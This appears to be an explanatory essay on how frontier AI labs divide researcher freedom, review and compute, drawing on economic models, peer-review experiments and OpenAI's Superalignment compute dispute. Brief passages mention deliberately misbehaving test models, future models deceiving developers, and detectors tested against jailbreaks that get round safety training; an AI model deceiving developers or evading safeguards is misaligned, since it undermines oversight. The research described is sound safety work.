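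If each researcher also uses chips worth c under either strategy, a useful free researcher costs (0.2 + c)/0.6 and a directed one costs 0.7 + c. Direction is then cheaper once c is above 0.55, a little under three times the base wage. An average of $16 million in chips per researcher is probably far above that level, but most researchers get much less. This gives labs another reason to allow freedom early and direct researchers late. A researcher who strays from useful work during small tests wastes mostly her own time, but she also wastes a lot of compute if she is using a large cluster.

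A company also has trouble getting researchers to accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, because it can take the freedom back. In the model, universities can commit to leaving scientists alone, whereas a company manager can always force them onto her preferred project, for example by buying equipment that suits no other. Yann LeCun had years of unusual freedom at Meta before Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind. A researcher who expects to lose that freedom will ask for the higher wage from the start. Google Brain's equal credits were a firmer guarantee than a manager's goodwill, but Google eventually abandoned them too.

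Aghion and colleagues then dropped the assumption that researchers who leave the practical work achieve nothing useful, since they may discover a new line of research. Suppose an idea could lead to one product in two stages, or to a more valuable one in five. The five-stage project might be the better investment at the wages of scientists who choose their own work, but unprofitable for a company that has to pay researchers extra to accept direction at every stage. The company would then put everyone on the two-stage project. This resembles the pull towards short-term work that Andrew Dai described at Google.

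Companies can also affect outside researchers by controlling the inputs those researchers need. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, uses the formal model to predict what university and company researchers do when essential research inputs become more open. In AI, those inputs include AI models whose parameters anyone can download. If a lab releases such a model, outsiders could pursue lines of research that the lab's managers would never pay for.

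### Six researchers and two methods

A lab also has to decide how many people should work on the same approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that a group of sensible scientists can get this wrong even if each of them correctly judges which approach is best. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), he imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all choose the method that is more likely to work, so nobody tries the other one, which happens to be the only one that can succeed.

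Kitcher also had a real case in mind, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could be large enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off with this minority, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

Suppose a lab has six researchers and two methods, A and B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). Every extra person halves the distance to the method's ceiling, so later arrivals add less than earlier ones. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

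1 − (1 − chance of A) × (1 − chance of B).

| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 59.1% | 0% | 59.1% |
| 5 and 1 | 58.1% | 20.0% | 66.5% |
| 4 and 2 | 56.3% | 30.0% | 69.4% |
| 3 and 3 | 52.5% | 35.0% | 69.1% |

The best split is four and two, just ahead of three and three. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the methods couldn't both work, so he added their chances together. Doing the same here would make three and three slightly better.

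A leader who knew these numbers could assign two people to B. Even if he thought B's ceiling was 10% rather than 40%, he should move one researcher there, because the sixth person on A adds only about one percentage point. A leader who puts everyone on his favourite method either is extremely sure that the alternative will fail or is overlooking how little the last few people add.

Researchers who care only about credit can reach the same split without a leader. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. With all six on A, each has a 59.1%/6 = 9.8% chance of the prize. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 20% chance. A second person can then raise his chance from 11.6% to 15% by joining her, but a third would lower his from 14.1% to 11.7%. The group therefore settles with four on A and two on B. The split is the same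 if both methods can work and, when both do, the two teams are equally likely to finish first.

Kitcher concluded that selfish scientists can sometimes serve science better than high-minded ones. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) similarly explains the practice of crediting whoever makes a discovery first as a way to allocate resources well.

This works only if a researcher's credit shrinks when more people join her team. Long author lists and shared credit for a successful flagship model can weaken her incentive to leave A for B. If every member of the winning team gets full credit, a researcher who leaves A gives up a 59.1% chance of that credit for a 20% one, so nobody goes to B. A bonus that depends on whether the lab as a whole succeeds would restore some of the incentive, because her move raises the lab's chance of success from 59.1% to 66.5%. But she may expect the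 bonus to be worth less to her career than having worked on the main bet.

B must also be something one person can usefully try. Kitcher considered methods that yield little progress until enough people work on them. Suppose there are 12 researchers, and that a method has no chance with fewer than four people and has its best chance with four or more. If all 12 work on A, each has a 60%/12 = 5% chance of the prize. A researcher who switches to B alone has no chance, so nobody switches. If four switch together, each of the four has a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one method works rises from 60% to 76%.

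Kitcher's remedy was "a certain amount of local autocracy". A laboratory director may be able to move a whole group to a neglected method, which individuals choosing freely can't do. At Google Brain, four colleagues could have pooled their credits and moved to such a method together. At OpenAI, a manager with a flexible pool of chips could play the director's role. Both arrangements let researchers move as a group without needing the company's leaders to agree.

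Scientists also differ in how willing they are to try something unusual. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled groups of followers and mavericks, and found that the mavericks led the followers to produce more. They concluded that a mixture was ideal in many fields. A lab's hiring may therefore matter as much as its rules for assigning chips. If it hires only followers, they may all end up on method A even though they are free to work on something else.

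### Secrecy, shared models and harm to outsiders

In Kitcher's model, researchers can see how many people are using each method. This may be roughly true inside one lab, but rival labs often hide their work. Suppose two labs have three researchers each and the same two methods. Each lab would do best by putting two people on A and one on B. If they share their results, they have the four-and-two split and a 69% chance of success. If they unknowingly do exactly the same experiments, the second lab adds nothing and the chance is only 56%. Secret efforts are unlikely to overlap completely, so in practice the chance will be between these two figures.

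Secrecy also weakens the argument for early freedom. Aghion and colleagues assumed that universities publish their results, so any academic can continue the work. A researcher who chooses her own projects at a frontier lab may find something that her employer neither uses nor lets anyone else see.

In Sah and Stiglitz's calculation, one bad project doesn't affect the value of the others, but in a large training run one bad change can, because every change acts on the same model. About 35% of approved changes are bad if either of two judges can approve a change, and about 12% are bad if both have to agree. If a run includes five approved changes and a single bad one ruins it, the run has a 12% chance of going well when either judge can approve a change and a 52% chance when both have to agree. Most bad changes do less damage than that, but the risk is another reason for several people to check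 what goes into the run.

The models also leave out most harm to people outside the organisation, so a lab might choose the wrong rule even if it calculates its own interests correctly. Suppose a bad project causes a loss of 5 to the lab and 15 to everyone else. Counting only its own loss, the lab lets either judge approve a project, which is worth 3.525 to the lab. With everyone's losses counted, that rule yields −0.3, while requiring both judges to approve would yield 2.3.

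Overload is more dangerous here too. Omar can accept Lena's proposals without checking them because they benefit him on average, but they may still harm other people. Aghion and Tirole discussed the legal view that an employer with the power to intervene should be liable when a subordinate causes harm and can't pay for it. They also described growing support among legal specialists for taking real authority into account, for instance by holding directors more liable if they oversee fewer activities. If courts did this, a lab could reduce its liability by giving its leaders more projects than they could check.

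One lab also cannot protect outsiders by adopting stricter rules if other labs can do the same project. The industry as a whole is a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead if any lab approves it. If five labs each have an independent 30% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If one lab becomes careful enough never to make this mistake, the chance falls only to about 76%.

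## Experiments on researcher freedom and on judging ideas

The formal models depend on numbers that nobody has published for a frontier lab, such as how much pay researchers will give up for freedom and how often a judge mistakes a bad idea for a good one. Economists and computer scientists have estimated similar quantities in medicine, biology and academic machine learning, where grants, job offers and conference submissions leave records.

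### Long grants with few conditions

Most American biologists depend on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, and may not get them renewed if a project goes badly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, instead appoints scientists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction.

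*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and worked under the usual NIH rules. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would make its funding look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 100 outstanding biologists, who each write two important papers a year, and 100 good ones, who each write one. HHMI appoints 50 of the outstanding ones and 10 of the good ones, and its funding has no effect on how many papers they write. Its 60 scientists will still average 1.83 important papers a year, while the other 140 average 1.36.

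To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from her earlier record and gave more weight to scientists whose records were rare in their group. In the example, a good biologist had a 10% chance, so each of the 10 whom HHMI appointed counts ten times, and each of the 90 it passed over counts 1/0.9 (about 1.1) times. An outstanding biologist counts twice in either group. Both groups then contain the equivalent of 100 outstanding and 100 good biologists, and both average 1.5 papers. Azoulay and colleagues also looked at how each scientist's output changed after the appointment, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

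On their preferred estimates, HHMI funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in the field by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, allowing for the papers' ages. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to improve, these weak papers should not have become more common. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks.

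However, HHMI scientists got a lot of money and prestige along with their freedom, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freedom. HHMI's committee may also have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps "too good to be true", and notes that Azoulay himself wasn't sure the model could grow beyond the narrow elite that HHMI funds.

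That last doubt matters less for a frontier lab, which also hires a narrow elite. A bigger difference is that a lab researcher with the same freedom still has to ask for chips. The nearest equivalent to an HHMI appointment might be a block of compute that nobody can take away for several years. Google Brain's credits came fairly close to this. Google now does nearly the opposite, letting large training runs interrupt smaller projects for months at a time. A lab that offered such blocks would have to expect more failed projects, and a manager who counted failures would probably end the scheme before it produced successes.

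### The price of a new topic

Funders who want scientists to work on a neglected subject can offer money for it. NIH does this with requests for applications, which set aside funds for a named topic. Scientists can ignore the request and apply for ordinary grants instead, so their choices show how much money it takes to get them to change subjects.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate what it costs to get scientists to change topic, and found that even a small change was expensive. In an earlier version of the paper, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a "qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra million dollars a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduced the abstract with these figures, which imply ordinary funding of about $330,000 a year. A summary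 from the American Economic Association says that scientists responded much more often to requests close to what they were already doing.

In the working paper, Myers thought that directed and undirected research had about the same balance of costs and benefits. In the published version he was more favourable to directed research, because the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

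A company doesn't have to hold a competition, because it can assign an employee to a new topic and keep paying the same salary. But some of what Myers measured still applies to employees. An expert in image models who moves to language models will find some of her knowledge less useful, and the lab gets less from her until she catches up. She may also dislike the new work and do it badly or leave. Myers's price reflects both the lost expertise and the dislike, but a lab needs different remedies for them, because she can rebuild her expertise with time but may continue to find the topic boring.

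Labs could also pay researchers to change fields. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists refocus their laboratories, and that funders nearly always expect research from the start. An AI company could give someone three months to learn a new area for the price of three months' salary and a few chips. Companies that close whole lines of research, as OpenAI did with video generation, would keep some experienced people this way, though only those willing to switch.

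### Pay and the freedom to publish

In the model where a company has to pay researchers extra to follow directions, the size of that extra pay largely determines when freedom is worth offering. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked for this extra pay in the salaries of biologists. Some companies let their researchers pursue and publish their own agenda, and others don't.

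Comparing salaries at the two kinds of company is misleading. Suppose Ana gets an offer of $100,000 from a company that would let her publish and one of $110,000 from a company that wouldn't. Ben, whom employers consider less able, gets offers of $80,000 and $88,000 from the same two companies. Ana takes the job that lets her publish, and Ben takes the one that doesn't. Their salaries alone suggest that freedom to publish comes with 14% more pay, although the company that allows publishing offered each of them about 9% less.

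Stern therefore collected all the job offers each postdoctoral biologist had received before accepting one, and compared offers to the same person. The jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. This held when he left out university jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person rather than across people. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* concludes that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, once their perceived ability is held constant.

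Companies let researchers take part in open science partly because researchers value it, but also because it may help the company hear about discoveries earlier. If that makes its researchers more productive, the company could afford to pay them more, so the discount Stern found may be smaller than the pay they would give up to do open science.

Averages also hide large differences between people. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much more an industry job would have to pay if it restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing without any extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less extra pay than those who valued them as contributions to knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more than their peers did.

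Both studies concern the freedom to publish at least as much as the freedom to choose a project, and a researcher at an AI lab can have one without the other. She may choose her own topic at a lab that withholds the paper, or publish freely on a topic her manager picked. If AI researchers resemble the biologists, a lab that tightens its publication rules will have to pay its best people the most to keep them, and will gradually fill up with people who don't mind secrecy. Those people may be excellent, but the lab would then find little demand for freedom among its staff, partly because it had driven away the people who wanted it most.

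Salaries at a frontier lab are small next to the cost of compute, so the lab may be able to use pay to help decide who gets free time, but it can't use pay to decide who gets most of the chips. Somebody has to judge the ideas, so it matters how well people can do that.

### Specialists and outsiders

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They asked for new ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces the body's hormones, and received 150 short proposals. The 12 best proposals each won $2,500 and shaped a second round with a million dollars in grants.

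They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators. Some were specialists in these diseases and some had never published on them. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or how anyone else had scored them. Because of the random assignment, specialists were no more likely than outsiders to receive good proposals, so any systematic difference between the two groups' scores came from the evaluators.

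The scores varied widely. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation, while differences between evaluators explained 19%, because some people were more generous than others. Boudreau and colleagues also measured how far each evaluator's expertise was from each proposal, by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. After allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators, the most distant evaluator gave a proposal about 0.86 points more than the closest one would have.

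This could change the outcome of a close competition. Suppose a proposal deserves 6.5 and gets the closest possible judges, who take off 0.86 points, while a rival deserves 6.0 and gets the most distant ones. The worse proposal wins by 6.0 to 5.64. More judges of the same kind wouldn't help. Averaging about 14 scores, the number each proposal received, reduces the random error from about 1.7 points for a single score to about 0.45, but it doesn't reduce the specialists' harshness. Sah and Stiglitz's result that enough judges can get almost everything right assumed that the judges' mistakes were independent.

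Boudreau and colleagues thought the specialists' lower scores were better explained by experts noticing more faults than by self-interest in marking down rivals' work. Their evidence suggested that the experts' rankings were more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, especially among the best proposals. If so, an expert's low score is still useful, as long as nobody compares it directly with an outsider's. A lab could have specialists rank the projects within their own area and have someone else divide chips between areas.

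The most novel proposals also got lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose slightly with small amounts of novelty, then dropped for the most novel fifth. The evidence for this is weaker than for the result on expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the author's record and the style of the proposal, but they couldn't rule out that highly novel projects really are worse on average. The competition measured opinions of the proposals, not how the projects turned out.

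The heads of research at frontier labs specialize in the dominant kind of language model. If they resemble the medical evaluators, they will mark down a radical alternative both because it is close to their own field and because it is highly novel. In a dispute like Jakub Pachocki's with Jerry Tworek over continual learning, the experiment gives some reason to trust the specialist's ability to spot flaws, but also some reason to want a second opinion from someone in a more distant field.

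### Two committees for the same papers

AI researchers have tested their own judgement on completed work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

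The conference grew more than fivefold over the next few years, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test with 882 papers from 2021. This time the committees disagreed about 203, or 23%. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the expected disagreement would have been

2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 35.1%.

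The committees did better than chance, but not by much, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if disagreements over borderline papers, where either decision was defensible, are counted as agreement. For 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject.

Agreeing on the very best papers was harder still. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three appeared on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. In general, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that accepting fewer papers made the decisions more arbitrary.

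This is a concern for a lab that concentrates its compute. If OpenAI has between 9 and 15 large bets among about 300 projects, it is picking the top 3% to 5%, close to the 3% that NeurIPS chose for special presentations. OpenAI's leaders have advantages over conference reviewers, who spend a few hours on a paper and can't ask for another experiment. The leaders know the researchers and can wait for the result of a medium-sized test. But the reviewers were judging completed research, while a lab has to commit its compute before the large run.

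Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 scores to find out where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper.

A reviewer's generosity is easy to correct for, because each reviewer scores several papers. After that correction, shared quality accounted for 1.28 units of the variation and personal opinion for 1.27. So about half of the variation in corrected scores came from opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

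Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but struggled to identify strong ones.

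Citations are a rough measure of importance, as they admit. Part of the weak correlation also comes from looking only at papers that had already done well. Similarly, height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than in the general population, because nearly all the players are tall. But a lab's leaders also face a preselected group when they choose between projects that have already passed a small test. They may reliably discard the weak projects but have much less idea which of the rest will matter most.

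Researchers aren't reliable judges of their own work either. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey at the 2021 conference in which the typical author gave her paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the acceptance rate was about 26%. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. So when Lena and her nine colleagues give very different forecasts for her idea, her confidence is weak evidence that she knows something the others don't.

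A second chance has some value when judges are this noisy. NeurIPS accepted a paper in the experiment if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Cortes and Lawrence also pointed out that inconsistent errors can be better than consistent ones, because the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. This is another reason to let several managers fund medium-sized projects.

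### Research ideas from people and from models

Conference reviewers and grant evaluators can't easily find out whether a rejected idea would have worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid people to carry out research ideas.

They started from their own 2024 experiment, in which experts compared people's research ideas with an AI system's without knowing which was which. The system had generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The experts judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. At the time, this looked like evidence that a language model might already have better research taste than the human researchers.

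For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea from a topic they knew. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas, and none was told the source. They could adjust details such as the datasets but had to keep the central method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing the ideas' source. The table gives average scores out of 10.

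| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and this result is firm. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. Reviewers of the completed projects could examine the experiments, and held them to a stricter standard, instead of having to guess from a proposal how well the method would work.

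In most cases, the experiment also found only a weak correlation between scores before and after execution. AI ideas that were rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting after execution. An expert panel choosing projects from the written ideas would have favoured the AI system's ideas and, on average, gained nothing by doing so.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Its successors are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. They are better evidence about the human reviewers, who have changed less. The ideas were also deliberately small, because one person had to be able to complete them in three months. An idea that needs a training run can fail in more ways between the proposal and the result.

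Si and colleagues suggested training models to predict how an idea would turn out, which would take less work than carrying it out. Wen, Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. On questions about language processing, the model chose correctly 64% of the time, while 25 human experts managed 49%, no better than chance. Across the full test of 1,585 pairs, the model reached 77%. OpenAI's o3, a strong model without this special training, also did no better than chance.

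In this setting, a model seems able to learn taste from examples. But picking the better of two published methods is only part of a research head's job. Both ideas in a pair had been good enough for somebody to develop and write up, and "better" meant scoring higher on a benchmark. A research head also has to decide whether the benchmark measures anything important. On unpublished ideas, the trained system was right about 64% of the time, which is useful but leaves many mistakes. A frontier lab has an advantage over Wen and colleagues because it could also train a predictor on its thousands of unpublished failed experiments.

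### More tests and the same chips

Judging an idea before trying it makes sense when trying it is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to have an idea carried out, which came to about $2,660 per idea before compute. A panel of four reviewers, at $50 each, cost $200. If coding agents could carry out the same idea for $100, a lab would do better to skip the panel and try every idea.

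The savings apply only to labour. Suppose a small test costs $10,000 in researcher time and $1,000 in compute, and the lab has $1.1 million to spend. It can run 100 tests. If agents cut the labour cost to $500, it can run 733, and compute rises from 9% of the cost of a test to two thirds. Even if labour became free, the lab could run only 1,100 tests, so after the first large gain, the number of tests is limited mainly by the cost of compute.

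The larger problem comes at the next stage. Suppose one small test in ten gives a promising result, and the lab has enough chips to try five ideas at a much larger scale. It used to choose them from 10 candidates, and now it has to choose from 73. Assume the candidates' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how the average value of the five chosen ideas depends on how closely the lab's judgement follows their true value.

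| Correlation between judgement and true value | Choosing from 10 | Choosing from 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 1 (perfect) | 13.7 | 19.4 |

A lab with good judgement gains a lot from having seven times as many candidates, while one that can only guess gains nothing. Any given improvement in judgement is now worth about two and a half times as much as before. Being able to test many more ideas has replaced judgement at the first stage, but it has made judgement more valuable at the second, when the lab chooses between tested ideas. The correlation of 0.5 may be too high, because the experts' first impressions predicted results only weakly in Si and colleagues' experiment, but a lab has more evidence to judge by once the ideas have been tested.

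More tests also produce more flukes. If a useless idea passes a small test 5% of the time, 100 useless ideas yield about five false successes and 733 yield about 37. Running a fresh test on each idea that passes would remove most of them, and agents make that easy as well, but it uses chips that the lab then can't use for new ideas.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and choose which ideas to pursue. By these numbers, choosing ideas is the most valuable decision. But nobody can read 733 reports closely. If an AI model summarises the results and recommends 20 of them, the research head keeps formal authority, but the model's recommendations largely determine the outcome, much as project leads' accounts do now.

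A filter like this could discard the ideas that most need human review. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research which found that language models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical validity and less weight to novelty than expert reviewers do. Human evaluators already give the most novel proposals low scores, so a lab that screened ideas with a model and then with human evaluators might rarely select an unusual one. The lab could check for this cheaply by running the larger test on a few randomly chosen rejected ideas and comparing their results with those of the ideas it selected.

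## How safety research is chosen and resourced

Safety research competes with a lab's other work for people and chips, but many of its benefits go to people who neither work at the lab nor pay it. A customer can see that a new model writes better code but not that it is less likely to deceive its developers two years from now.

Leaders with a roadmap can make a model's release depend on safety work. If a model can't launch until a team has tested whether it helps people make weapons, everyone waiting for the launch wants that team to have enough chips. A researcher studying the ways that far more capable models might mislead their developers doesn't get this support, because no launch depends on her results.

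Researchers who choose their own projects may well pick an interesting safety question, and some joined the lab to work on one. They are less likely to volunteer to read 5,000 transcripts in search of a rare fault, or to keep old tests working on new models. Leaders who control the chips can also overrule the researchers' choices.

Some problems appeal to neither group. Repeating a rival's safety experiment to check the result improves no product and earns a scientist little credit. Suppose leaders would fund such a project with probability 0.05, and a researcher with spare chips would independently take it up with probability 0.05. If either can start it, its chance is still only

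1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Suppose a project goes ahead if either a lab's leadership or its researchers back it. If each independently has a 0.6 probability of backing the project, it has an 84% chance of going ahead. The chance is lower for problems that neither is likely to back, so a lab that mixes top-down and bottom-up choice will still not work on most unpopular problems.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

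In July 2023 OpenAI's leaders tried to protect work on a long-term problem by creating a team for it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its job was to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, which means getting them to do what people intend. They wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. They would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to check whether their tests detected the worst faults.

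The company's leaders picked a goal that wasn't tied to a product, set a date and put a co-founder in charge. They promised the effort 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool" in a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. The team's chips came out of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra, or "flex", compute between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

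Four people told The New Yorker that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the team couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas.

When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic, according to The New Yorker. He resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into other research. About 25 people remained to be reassigned.

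OpenAI denies that it broke its promise. In a letter to American senators that summer, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would continue to keep it, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that the 20% was compute for safety work across the company over several years, and that OpenAI had never meant it for one team alone. Sam Altman repeated this on social media the next day, according to NDTV.

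The original announcement supports part of this defence. Sutskever and Leike called their team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, they promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. A lab that spent 18% of its compute on stopping its chatbot from giving dangerous advice and 2% on superintelligence alignment would keep the 2024 version of the promise in full but deliver only a tenth of the 2023 version.

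The promised amount is unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest at the end. If OpenAI meant the last of these, nobody could show before 2027 that it had broken the promise.

The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. The New Yorker said the promise might be worth more than a billion dollars. A billion dollars spread evenly over four years is $250 million a year, which by Epoch AI's estimates is just under 4% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about 1.5% in 2025. The 1% to 2% that the team reportedly had is closer to the promise than it first looks, but it is still at most about half of an even share for 2024, and old chips are less powerful. OpenAI doesn't seem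 to have published the figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team was short of compute. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and no one left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case keeping Sutskever might not have been enough. Either way, OpenAI's leaders had given the team a four-year goal but reconsidered its allocation of chips every three months.

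After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on much more powerful models. There is a reasonable scientific case for this, because researchers can test whether a safety method fails on a real model but cannot yet do so on a superintelligent one. Safety researchers may also hear about a new model's faults sooner if they work beside the people training it. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes contrasted the new arrangement with keeping these researchers "cloistered", but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority.

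Researchers who join a larger group may also have to give up the question they were working on. OpenAI told Rosie Campbell in late 2024 that it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified in court in 2026 that the company let team members look for other jobs there, but she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted and left. Fortune named eight more safety researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Altman explained such departures by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

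The New Yorker asked OpenAI for interviews with researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. A representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," Tech Brew reported. The representative's confusion over a term is weak evidence about what researchers do, and OpenAI was still studying models trained on bad advice in 2025. Altman gave the magazine a more informative description, saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

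### DeepMind's interpretability team changes its mind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed direction largely because of its own results. It spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would match a concept people could recognise, such as anger or a programming error.

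Nobody had a list of the correct concepts to check the dictionary against. The team had been measuring how accurately a few items could rebuild the original numbers, but it didn't know how much accuracy was enough. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried the tool on a practical job, detecting requests from users who wanted something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others, some of which used unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training).

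The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest possible detectors. It multiplies each number in the model's list by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one dictionary item failed even on the training examples. One with about 20 items did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

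Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed course for this result alone, but after other groups found similar weaknesses on other tasks, they announced in March 2025 that they were giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They kept using the tool for some purposes, since it had helped them find faults in their own data. They suspected that the field had invested too much in it, but they didn't tell everyone else to stop.

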